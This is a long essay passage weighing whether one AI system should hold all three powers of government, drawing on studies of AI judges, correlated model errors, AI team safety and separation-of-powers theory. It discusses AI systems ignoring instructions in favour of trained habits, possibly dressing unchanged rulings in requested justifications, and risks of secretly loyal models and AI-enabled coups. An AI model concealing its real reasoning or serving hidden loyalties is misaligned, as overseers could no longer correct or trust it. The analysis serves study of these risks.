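Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran ran the first of these experiments. They had thought that AI judges might be cheap, accurate and tireless, without a human judge's ideology or career ambitions. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated a 2016 experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. The defendant, a senior military officer, had supported an army that attacked civilians.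 The judges had to decide whether the prosecution needed to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the earlier ruling included in the case file. Some judges read about a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while others read about a Serb who mocked the tribunal. One ruling held that prosecutors did not need to prove specific direction, which supported the conviction, and the other held that they did, which supported acquittal. Neither ruling was binding, but a judge would normally give it some weight, whereas the defendant's later conduct had no obvious legal relevance.

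Posner and Saran tested each of the four versions 25 times on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, too long for the model to read along with the other documents, so it used its own summaries of the judgments. The table shows roughly how often each group upheld the conviction, including law students whom Spamann and Klöhn tested later.

| | Federal judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
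|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ruling supports conviction | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Earlier ruling supports acquittal | 86% | 60% | 76% |

The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction when the earlier ruling supported acquittal. This makes little legal sense, and Posner and Saran suggest that the small number of judges may explain it. The judges also seemed to respond to the defendant's character. When the earlier ruling supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, they upheld only about 40% of the convictions, while GPT-4o upheld all of them.

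GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling less closely than this comparison suggests. It still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the ruling supported acquittal, more than the students did. This may be because it had learned that most appeals fail. It disagreed with these convictions much more often when Posner and Saran asked it to take the role of a legal scholar instead of a judge and assess the trial court.

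The written reasons also differed, with GPT-4o mentioning precedent in 99% of its decisions while the judges did so in 61% of theirs. Three judges gave reasons that contradicted their verdicts, which GPT-4o never did, though the judges had only an hour. No judge mentioned sympathy for the defendant. If written opinions routinely leave out what influenced the judge, a model trained on them will learn an idealised version of judging.

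Posner and Saran also ran the experiment on newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Most decided more like students than like judges, but they were not equally impartial. Llama 4 Scout, unlike GPT-4o, favoured the sympathetic defendant.

### A car crash and a damages cap

Because a war-crimes appeal is an unusual case, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, also repeated a second experiment that used a more ordinary case. In a 2024 paper, Daniel Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges to rule on an invented car accident. A woman is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

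Which state's law applied depended on where the court was. Wyoming courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened, a clear rule. South Dakota courts apply a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic, making eight versions in all.

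GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and reached the answer the experimenters considered correct in all 200 runs. The judges did so in 52% of their decisions. Other models had mixed results:

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| US federal judges | 52% |
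| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The most advanced models did best, and stronger ones have appeared since, so a current model would probably match GPT-5. This is good evidence for the second premise in cases where the law is clear and the facts are undisputed.

Consistency alone is not enough. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, perhaps because it defaulted to the law of the state where the two people lived. Its decisions were completely predictable, but half of them were wrong. If Wyoming replaced its judges with GPT-4.1, the model would make the same mistake in every accident case of this kind. Human judges would at least disagree with one another, which would give an appeal court a reason to review the question.

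### Following the law and judging well

When the human judges departed from the expected answer, they often did so by not applying the Kansas cap on damages. They applied it in 31% of their decisions, although the law called for it in 46%. They seem to have disliked leaving a badly injured woman with a third of her damages, and they avoided the cap more often under South Dakota's loose standard than under Wyoming's rule.

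Some of these decisions may not have been errors. South Dakota's standard tells judges to consider where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there. Posner and Saran doubt that this was wrong, so the 52% figure probably makes the judges look more careless than they were.

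The judges took part in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. The highest courts of 14 states have rejected similar caps. A court system that applied every existing rule perfectly would have kept applying the Kansas cap until a legislature repealed it.

The judges in the experiment were not necessarily right to avoid the cap. Their task was to choose between two states' laws, not to decide whether either law was constitutional. The Kansas court avoided the cap in a better way, by rejecting the rule openly and giving reasons that lawyers could criticise. An AI judge might do well to apply the rule and report that the result seemed unjust, as long as someone else had the power to change the rule.

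In their first paper, Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided cases much as law students did and few people would prefer a student to an experienced judge. This comparison is less decisive than they suggest, because students may be better at ignoring a defendant's charm, even though they know less about witnesses, clients and the effects of a ruling.

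Following the rules closely can produce better results when the law has one measurable goal. New York law required judges to set bail based on the risk that a defendant would not return to court, but many also considered how serious the crime was. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose 2018 study Posner and Saran discuss, trained a model to predict this risk. They estimated that using it could cut the number of people in jail by 41.9% with no increase in crime. But most major disputes cannot be reduced to predicting a single number. A judge who decides where a child should live must weigh several goals, and nobody can later observe how the other choice would have turned out.

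Models have been less reliable on harder cases. Posner and Saran cite an experiment in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 decided the same legal disputes several times, at a setting meant to reduce randomness. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi also found that small changes in wording could change a model's answer and that different models often disagreed. These were older models, but the results suggest that even models with perfect scores on a clear rule may be unreliable in cases where good lawyers disagree.

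A judge in a hard case also has to be open to argument without just siding with the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026) designed a test for this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They had AI advocates of different abilities argue both sides of 15 appeals before AI judges. Human judges had split on all 15, and five each came from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. If the verdict changes when only the advocate changes, the advocate's skill has decided the case.

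Suttle and Lillis note earlier research, on subjects other than law, in which larger models and those that reason step by step were harder to persuade. This is somewhat reassuring, but a judge who could never be persuaded would make a hearing pointless. A company with access to the same model as an AI judge could also try 10,000 versions of its argument in private and bring the most effective one to court, which it could not do with a human judge.

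Full delegation would make the judges' score even less informative. In both experiments, people had written the laws and earlier rulings that the AI followed. A system with all three powers would write its own, so it could follow precedent in every case and repeat a bad decision indefinitely.

### AI as a drafter

Drafting is harder to test than judging because no one can specify the right answer in advance. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents can already write many kinds of legal text, including legislation and constitutions. In 2023, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft a bylaw about stolen water meters and told his colleagues where it came from only after they had passed it. The draft was evidently good enough to pass, but that is a low standard for a system that might replace a city council.

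A stricter test would have AI and human drafters write bills from the same policy instructions, then pay lawyers to look for loopholes in both sets without knowing who wrote which. The simulated town that Wang and colleagues built had a company looking for loopholes, but no human legislature to compare with the AI. The simulation therefore supports the claim that AI lawmaking can be better than no lawmaking, but the second premise requires AI lawmaking to be better than what people have now.

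Kolt expects AI to change the nature of law as well as how quickly people can produce it. Legal doctrine could become more centralised, more brittle and easier for AI agents to reshape. If so, testing bills individually would miss an important problem. Each bill might be well written, while the law as a whole came to depend on one model's patterns of reasoning.

### Broughel and Caputo on bureaucracy

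Even if AI made every public office more capable, the offices might not serve people better. The legal scholar Nick Caputo argued that bureaucracy would survive powerful AI and perhaps grow with it. He sees bureaucracy as the way a society perceives, reasons, decides and remembers on a large scale, and thinks AI could improve all four. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, published in August, Broughel (2026) replied that Caputo had described what agencies can do but left out what their officials have reason to do.

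Broughel, an economist, takes his main example from how US agencies write regulations. An agency has to publish its proposal, invite comments and consider them, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignores an important comment. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed 52 programme offices, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes.

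A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so an agency could assume that whoever sent one probably had something at stake and knew something about the subject. AI lets anyone produce an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing. Broughel compares the likely result to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer less for all of them, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, officials who cannot tell informed comments from worthless ones may discount them all, and people with real knowledge will have less reason to write.

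People faked public opinion even before this technology existed. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal net-neutrality rules were fabricated. Such fraud is a serious problem for the plan in *Evolving governance*, because if an AI government took its instructions from online polls, people could change the law by forging responses.

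Broughel also worries that officials could keep making decisions for the same reasons as before and use AI to write more convincing justifications, which he calls "scrutability theater". The agency would publish more analysis and look more transparent, but readers would learn no more about its actual reasons.

In a reply published with the essay, Caputo accepts that agencies need better incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly. For example, a citizens' group that can't afford a team of economists might use AI to check a 900-page cost-benefit analysis overnight and show a court any errors.

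Full delegation would solve part of Broughel's problem by replacing officials, who have careers to protect, with an AI that has none. But companies and citizens would still have reasons to mislead the system, and the people who maintained it would have their own interests, as the corruption charges at the agency behind Albania's AI minister suggest. Caputo's solution would also be much harder to use, because it depends on courts and legislators having AI of their own. In a fully delegated state, the same system would write a rule, defend it and hear challenges to it.

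### Would the AI keep to its goals?

Most advocates take the third premise for granted, which makes it easy to overlook. *Evolving governance*, for example, describes the AI as an unbiased coordinator that carries out the will of the people. Alexander is more careful and makes full alignment a condition of handing over power.

A system could keep pursuing its goal and still do harm if it misjudged its situation. Suppose a finance ministry runs a drill in which an AI freezes the bank accounts of 5,000 fictional tax evaders, but a technician loads a file of real taxpayers by mistake. An official would probably stop when the first angry taxpayer phoned. The ministry had told the AI to expect a simulation, however, so the AI might decide that the call was part of the drill.

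The third premise would hold in this case, because the AI would never have abandoned the goal the ministry gave it. A government would therefore also need the AI to notice when the situation no longer matched its instructions, and then stop or ask.

Giving a system new goals may also fail to change its behaviour much. In the war-crimes experiment, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too. The model acknowledged the defendant's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should consider justice and consequences as well as rules. It still upheld the conviction, adding some policy reasons.

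GPT-4o's training apparently influenced it more than the instruction did. Newer models may be easier to redirect, but the result shows that a system can act on goals other than those in its instructions. If a parliament ordered its AI to put more weight on rehabilitating prisoners, the AI might impose the same prison terms as before and only add paragraphs about rehabilitation to its rulings.

Goals that never changed could also cause trouble. A system started in 1950 with fixed goals would have enforced that year's morality for the rest of the century. The system needs to resist tampering and its own drift but accept legitimate changes, so it has to distinguish legitimate changes from the rest. Nobody has shown how to guarantee this. Barak wants people to keep control of AI, but according to Mowshowitz, he expects them to lose it quickly on the current path.

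### A law that takes 20 months

Only the fourth premise favours a single system. Solum's traffic authority, SAITA, illustrates this premise, although he does not argue for it. The United Arab Emirates' plan to link laws with court rulings and speed up lawmaking by as much as 70% is a more modest version.

A hypothetical example shows where such a time saving would have to come from. A law takes 20 months to pass. Officials spend six months on drafting and analysis, and consultation, debate and voting take the other 14.

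| | Drafting and analysis | Consultation, debate and voting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| Instant drafting | 0 | 14 months | 14 months |
| A 70% cut | 0 | 6 months | 6 months |

AI that drafted and analysed the bill instantly would cut the total time by 30%. To cut it by 70%, the government would also have to remove eight months of consultation, debate and voting.

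Some of those eight months are probably waste, such as weeks when a finished bill waits to be scheduled. AI could also summarise responses and answer legislators' questions the same day. But a farmers' association needs time to discover that a bill exists, work out what it would cost its members and agree on a response. The survey that Broughel cites suggests that such responses often improve the rules, so cutting the time for them could lead to worse laws.

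A system with all three powers could skip the 14 months and revise its rules every night, but it would still have to wait for evidence. Suppose a junction averages ten crashes a month, and a new signal reduces the true average to nine. The monthly count varies by about three either way by chance alone. If the system compared the month before the change with the month after, it would see an increase more than a third of the time and might remove a signal that worked.

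A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference once it is twice as large as its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. For crash counts, the standard error of the difference between two monthly averages is √((10 + 9)/n), where n is the number of months before and after the change. The difference here is one crash a month, so the system needs

1 = 2 × √(19/n), which gives n = 76.

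It would need more than six years of data on each side of the change. If the signal had halved crashes, less than three months on each side would be enough.

An AI government could shorten the wait by testing the signal at many places at once. With 100 similar junctions, it could detect even the small improvement within a month. Continuous revision therefore has advantages for rules that apply in many places and have quick, measurable effects. It helps much less with pensions or schools, where a state has only one national policy at a time and the results take decades to appear. Frequent changes also make compliance more expensive, since a café owner who builds a ramp to meet one month's standard may have to rebuild it to meet the next month's.

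The premise that fast feedback requires one system to hold all three powers is also doubtful. Police and courts could send their data to a separate legislature every day, and the legislature could use its own AI to propose changes. Combining the functions would save the time it takes to get another body's agreement. In a flood or an epidemic, people can die because of that delay, but many constitutions deal with this by giving the executive emergency powers that expire.

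### What do the gains have to outweigh?

The handoverists who compare government to self-driving cars accept something close to the fifth premise, while Amodei's reply to Mills's article rejects it.

The relevant alternative to an AI government is a human government that also uses AI, but advocates tend to compare AI government with the present one. Suppose public services score 50 out of 100 today. They might score 80 if officials used AI and kept the power to decide, and 85 under full delegation. Full delegation would then raise the score by 35 points, but only five of those points would come from replacing the officials.

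The real numbers are unknown, and the gap could be larger if officials often overruled good advice. The experiments on judging provide little evidence of its size, because they compare an AI with unaided judges rather than with judges who can consult one. But the losses from merging the three powers arise almost entirely under full delegation. A state that kept its courts and legislature separate could have most of the speed and still have someone to overrule the AI.

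## What separation of powers does, and whether an AI state can do without it

Keeping someone who can overrule an AI government takes time and money, so the case for it depends on what it prevents. Dividing the powers of government stops ambitious rulers from abusing people and catches mistakes that rulers make in good faith. An AI ruler would affect these two functions differently.

### Montesquieu and Madison

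The French writer Montesquieu set out the classic case for separating powers in Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). According to Vile's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* (1998), he took much of the idea from John Locke and from English writers of his own time, but gave new attention to the courts.

Montesquieu defined political liberty as the peace of mind people have when they believe they are safe. By this definition, a ruler who never harms anyone can still take away people's liberty if they have good reason to fear that he might. Montesquieu observed that people with power tend to abuse it and push it as far as it will go, and that "virtue itself has need of limits". His remedy was to divide power so that those who hold it check one another. A ruler who both makes and executes the law can write tyrannical laws and enforce them tyrannically. A judge who also makes the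 law has arbitrary control over people's lives, and one who also holds executive power can behave like an oppressor. Montesquieu thought most European kingdoms were moderate because their kings, who held the other two powers, left judging to their subjects. This suggests that keeping even one function separate gives people some protection.

In *The Federalist 47* (1788), James Madison defended the proposed US Constitution against critics who said it blended the three powers too much. He agreed with them about the danger, calling the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether the rulers were one or many, and whether they were hereditary, self-appointed or elected. But he argued that Montesquieu had never asked for complete separation. Montesquieu admired the British constitution, under which the king could veto laws and appointed the judges.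 In Madison's reading, a free constitution fails when the same person or group holds the whole power of more than one branch.

Solum's imaginary traffic authority could pass Madison's test if a human legislature could rewrite its mandate and a human court could overturn its rulings. An AI with full legislative, executive and judicial power would fail, even if it were elected, because Madison's definition covers elected rulers too.

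In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison explained how the branches could stay separate in practice. Each needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and no branch should depend on another for its pay. Members also need the legal means and the personal motive to resist the other branches. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". A senator defends the Senate's powers partly because they are his own, so the arrangement can work even if he is not especially good.

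Both writers had much less to say about catching honest mistakes. Montesquieu thought that many people often make laws better than one person, and he wanted the legislature to be able to examine how the executive had carried out its laws. Alexander Hamilton was more explicit in No. 73 of the same series of essays, where he defended the president's veto by arguing that a measure is less likely to contain errors of haste or shared passion if more people, in different situations, examine it.

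### A ruler without ambition

Madison also gave advocates of AI government one of their best arguments. He wrote that "if angels were to govern men", the government would not need any controls. An AI has no children to enrich and no retirement to pay for. If developers could build one whose only aim was to carry out the goals people had given it, it would have no ambition to counteract, and checks designed for that purpose would be a needless expense.

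Madison noted in his essay that one way to protect minorities is to set up an authority that does not depend on society, such as a hereditary monarch. He considered this "a precarious security" because such a ruler might support the majority's injustice as readily as the minority's rights, and might turn against both. This objection applies even if the ruler is not ambitious. As Zhou argued, even a well-meaning AI would have to side with some people against others, and if it consistently took the wrong side, no rival would have both the power and the motive to stop it.

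The bigger problem is that the argument covers only the AI's motives. Some people would have to write the system's objectives, and some might be able to change its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. Those people would be as ambitious as anyone else. An ambitious minister in an ordinary state has to win over legislators, officials and judges separately, but someone who controlled the weights of a fully delegated system could change all three branches at once.

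### The people behind the system

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this kind of danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They point out that even dictators currently rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do all this work would remove that limit. They identify three sources of risk:

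- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Developers could give a system a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect.
- A few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves.

All three would remain even if developers solved alignment.

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) describes people's willingness to refuse as an "implicit" guardrail. Employees turn down illegal tasks or tell the public about them, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under direct orders. These protections rarely appear in a constitution, so a designer who replaced each office with software might remove them without noticing.

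Full delegation would also weaken one of the main safeguards Forethought recommends, a rule that AI systems obey the law. The rule limits whoever controls the system if somebody else writes the law, but if the system also legislates, they can have it legalise an order before giving it. The ministers behind Robodebt lacked this power, because they could not edit the reasoning of the tribunal members who rejected its debts.

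*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November post from Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves heads of government. In the two most likely scenarios, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or the leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Scenarios that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%.

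These figures are mostly gut estimates with wide ranges, and they do not measure the risk of full delegation in particular. The 8% is based on the argument that a company trying to take power would have to get past its own government, which could see the attempt coming and has the means to stop it. The government would be a much weaker obstacle if it ran on that company's AI.

An advocate could reply that the state should lock up the weights and require, say, five of seven trustees to approve any change. That would help, and it fits with Forethought's other recommendations, which include audits for secret loyalties, security that holds even against a company's senior executives, and military AI from more than one supplier. However, the trustees would themselves be a new separation of powers. The lock would work only if no single person could appoint, pay or frighten all of them, and if they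 had a reason to say no. Even if the AI had no ambition, the state would still have to prevent abuse, although it would have seven trustees to watch instead of thousands of officials.

### A million decisions

Even if nobody abused the system, it would make mistakes. Suppose a welfare office makes one million decisions a year. Human officials get 5% of them wrong, and a separate tribunal reviews the decisions and catches 60% of the errors. An AI gets only 1% wrong. If it reviews its own work, it catches 10% of its errors, because the reasoning that led to a wrong decision usually approves it the second time as well. The number of errors that remain is

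decisions × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught).

| | Wrong at first | Caught on review | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials, independent review | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| AI, reviewing itself | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| AI, independent review | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

On these figures, the AI that reviews itself leaves fewer than half as many errors as the human system. An advocate could fairly say that a good enough decision-maker needs less checking. But the AI has to be quite accurate. If e is its error rate, it beats the human system only when

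1,000,000 × e × 0.9 < 20,000, so e must be below about 2.2%.

An AI that got 3% wrong would leave 27,000 errors. Either result is plausible, since in the experiments on AI judging the best models made no errors on a clear question of law, while others got half the cases wrong.

The bottom row of the table matters most for full delegation. Using the AI with independent review leaves 5,000 fewer errors than letting it review itself, so the office would do best to adopt the AI and keep the tribunal.

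The tribunal still has to be worth its cost. If a review costs £50, checking every decision costs £50 million, or £10,000 for each of the 5,000 extra errors it removes. Reviewing only the cases that people complain about would be much cheaper, but it works only if most people who receive a wrong decision realise it and can afford to challenge it.

All these rates are invented, and the conclusion is most sensitive to the 10%. An AI that caught 60% of its own errors would do as well as one with a tribunal. Self-review could improve if the AI approached each case differently the second time or looked up information it had not used the first time.

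### When every mistake is the same one

The totals in the table also don't show how the errors are distributed. One human official misreads a payslip and another forgets a deadline. If their mistakes were independent, chance would rarely move the total of 20,000 by more than about 300 in a year. Real officials share manuals and training, so the total would vary more. An AI that makes every decision is an extreme case of shared error, because if it misunderstands a rule, it misunderstands it for everyone the rule affects. This is called a common-mode error.

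Suppose the AI's 1% error rate is only a long-run average. In most years it gets 0.5% of decisions wrong, but about one year in 20, after an update or a change in the law, it misreads a common situation and gets 10.5% wrong.

| Errors remaining | Ordinary year | Bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials, independent review | About 20,000 | About 20,000 | 20,000 |
| AI, reviewing itself | 4,500 | 94,500 | 9,000 |
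| AI, independent review | 2,000 | 42,000 | 4,000 |

The averages are the same as before, but in a bad year the AI that reviews itself leaves almost five times as many errors as the human system. A government that tested the AI for three years would probably see only ordinary years and conclude that it was four times as good as its officials.

The table probably understates the difference between the two kinds of review. An AI that has misread a rule is likely to misread it again when it checks its work, so it might catch almost none of the extra errors. An independent tribunal might catch more than 60%, because thousands of identical mistakes are easier to notice than thousands of different ones. Tribunal members recognised from individual cases that Robodebt's averaging was flawed.

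One advantage of common-mode errors is that a single correction can fix them all. Once the office found the misreading, it could correct every affected case overnight, whereas scattered human errors have to be found one at a time. But somebody first has to recognise the mistake, and in a fully delegated state people would complain to the system that made it.

Holding all three functions would also let a mistake spread from one to another. Suppose the AI has a faulty idea of which disabilities prevent people from working. It writes that idea into the benefit rules, refuses claims because of it and dismisses the appeals. When it later checks how well the rules are working, it finds that hardly any appeals have succeeded, so its own rulings look like evidence that the rules are sound.

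### Three copies of one model

A possible remedy is to give each branch its own AI. The cheapest way would be to run three copies of one model and instruct them to act as the legislature, the executive and the courts.

Montesquieu described a human version of this in Venice. The republic gave its legislative, executive and judicial powers to three bodies, but their members all belonged to the same group of nobles, which made them "almost one and the same power". In a passage Madison quoted elsewhere in *The Federalist Papers*, Thomas Jefferson similarly complained that all of Virginia's powers ended up with the legislature, and he thought it was no relief that "a plurality of hands" exercised them. Copies of one model would also fail Madison's requirement that the branches have little say in choosing one another's members, because the same company would have trained them all.

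Copies of one AI system can still catch some of each other's mistakes. In the research on tax software, AI agents did better when some of them tested the others' work. A copy that sees only the finished decision, or has instructions to look for faults, may notice a missing document or an arithmetic error, but it is less likely to notice a mistaken belief that it shares with the copy that made the decision.

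Dividing the work can even make a group of AIs less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

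With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was only 3 points when the same model built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation. How safely a model behaved alone was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main reason in the sepsis task. Agents in teams kept to their own assignments and were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it was harmful and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for less of it in the news task. A government with AI branches could have the same problem if the legislature passed a doubtful law assuming that the court would deal with it, while the court assumed that the legislature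 had checked the facts. Human branches do this too, but an opposition party or a newspaper often has a motive to point it out.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable solution was for the manager to write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it. A constitution could not easily copy this, because an AI court that could rewrite any law or executive decision would hold the combination of powers that Madison warned about. The state might instead require the court to examine the combined effects of the other branches' decisions, and allow it to suspend those decisions but not replace them. Nobody has tested whether that would work as well.

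The experiment is a limited guide to government because all the agents were cooperating on a shared goal, whereas Madison wanted branches that would resist each other. Developers could train an AI court to be suspicious of an AI legislature, which might make the court check more carefully. But the court would still have trouble finding errors that seemed correct to both.

### Models from different makers

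A state could instead buy each branch's AI from a different company. That should help if the companies' models make different mistakes, but research suggests they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second good model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

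Kim and colleagues also had some of the models grade the others. The graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, sometimes by a large amount if the same company had made both. Earlier studies had raised the concern that models are biased towards their own output, but this result can occur without such bias, because a grader may mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same wrong answer. The graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves. An AI court from the same company as the AI legislature might therefore uphold too many bad laws, and a court less capable than the legislature might strike down good ones.

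In another of their experiments, a simulated job market, up to 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job. But the result suggests that if an AI agency wrongly turned someone down, an AI tribunal and an AI ombudsman might turn her down for the same reason.

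Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent judgement a panel of different models provides. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

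Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Using only the best model from each company reduced this to 1.9. By the same formula, three AI branches with this correlation would be worth about 1.7 votes, and three identical copies only one.

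A law normally has to get past every branch, so the most relevant cases are those in which all the models agreed. The nine models gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Approval by the legislature, the executive and the court would therefore give a citizen less reason for confidence in a law than she might think.

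People are not fully independent either. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three similar sets of sentences. People disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may not have been mistakes. But nine models were worth only about two votes on a separate test whose questions had definite right answers. These were short tasks, and several of the models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to an AI government. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make more similar errors, which gives some reason to doubt that newer models would be much more independent.

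Buying the models from several companies would be more useful for preventing abuse. An executive at one company could not secretly change all three branches, even if the models had almost the same blind spots. But the companies would have to be independent of one another, and one official allowed to write the objectives for all the models could undo much of the benefit.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Influence on Structure of Power*, Nizov (2025) proposes dividing authority by area of expertise instead of by branch. If health, transport and taxation each had a different AI, a fault in the tax AI might not affect hospitals. But if the health AI made the rules, applied them and heard the complaints, a patient would have no more protection from it than from a single AI that ran everything.

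### Human branches with their own AI

People who read a file and hear from the claimant bring information and experience that another model may lack, but they are slow. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks which evolved over centuries to work at human speed will carry over to AI. If an AI agency makes a million decisions overnight and a court can hear 50 cases a day, the court would need almost 55 years to review them all.

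Fisher suggests that the legislature and the courts use AI to oversee an automated executive, with people still in charge. In the welfare example, a court's AI could search the million decisions for groups of similar cases with suspicious results, and human judges could hear a few cases from each group. This would work especially well for common-mode errors, because one well-chosen case can reveal a mistake that affects thousands of people.

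The court would have to avoid the agency's model, since it might classify the suspicious results as normal. A model from another company would be somewhat better. The judges should also pick some cases at random, without help from any AI, to have a chance of finding errors that both models missed. They would need enough time and legal training to decide those cases on their own.

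## Legal authority, consent and accountability

A government that wanted to give one AI system all three powers would need legal authority, which most constitutions do not provide. There are usually limits on how much of its power a legislature can delegate and to whom. A legislature also cannot give away the power of the courts, because it does not hold that power. Even if a state found a lawful route, people could still ask whether they had consented and who would answer for the system's mistakes.

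### How much power can Congress pass on?

Article I of the US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not transfer that power, but it may let an agency work out the details of a law. To tell the two apart, judges ask whether Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle", meaning a policy for the agency to pursue and limits on its authority.

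The leading recent ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires phone companies to fund cheaper service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. At the start of 2022 the charge was 25.2% of the relevant revenue. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given the FCC its power to tax by setting no maximum charge in the statute.

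Six of the nine justices disagreed. The statute required the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount and described who should benefit and which services qualified, so the FCC could not collect more than those services cost. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, thought a numerical cap could be a weaker limit than these terms. A law that let the FCC collect anything up to $5 trillion would have met the challengers' test and left the agency almost free to do as it liked.

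According to the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court has struck down a statute under the nondelegation doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. A mandate as specific as that of Solum's imaginary traffic authority, which is to reduce waiting times at one junction, would probably satisfy the doctrine.

Full delegation would be much less likely to pass the test. Congress has to give more guidance when the power is wider, so an agency needs more guidance to regulate the whole economy than to define a "country elevator" for storing grain. An instruction to govern well would cover every subject and rule out almost nothing. Judges also ask whether the statute lets courts and the public check that the agency has followed it, but an AI that was also the court would be checking its own compliance.

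A government could try to give one AI all three powers gradually, through a series of delegations that were each lawful. According to SCOTUSblog, the appeals court in the FCC case had ruled that two delegations might be unconstitutional together even if each was valid alone. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the two delegations raised separate issues. It contrasted them with a 2010 case in which two restrictions on the president's power to dismiss officials had made each other worse. Laws that removed one check after another on the same AI would look more like the 2010 case.

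Some justices would limit delegation more than the majority did. Three dissented, and Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote separately that delegations to independent agencies raise additional problems because the president cannot freely dismiss their heads. This concern would be stronger for an AI that no president could overrule.

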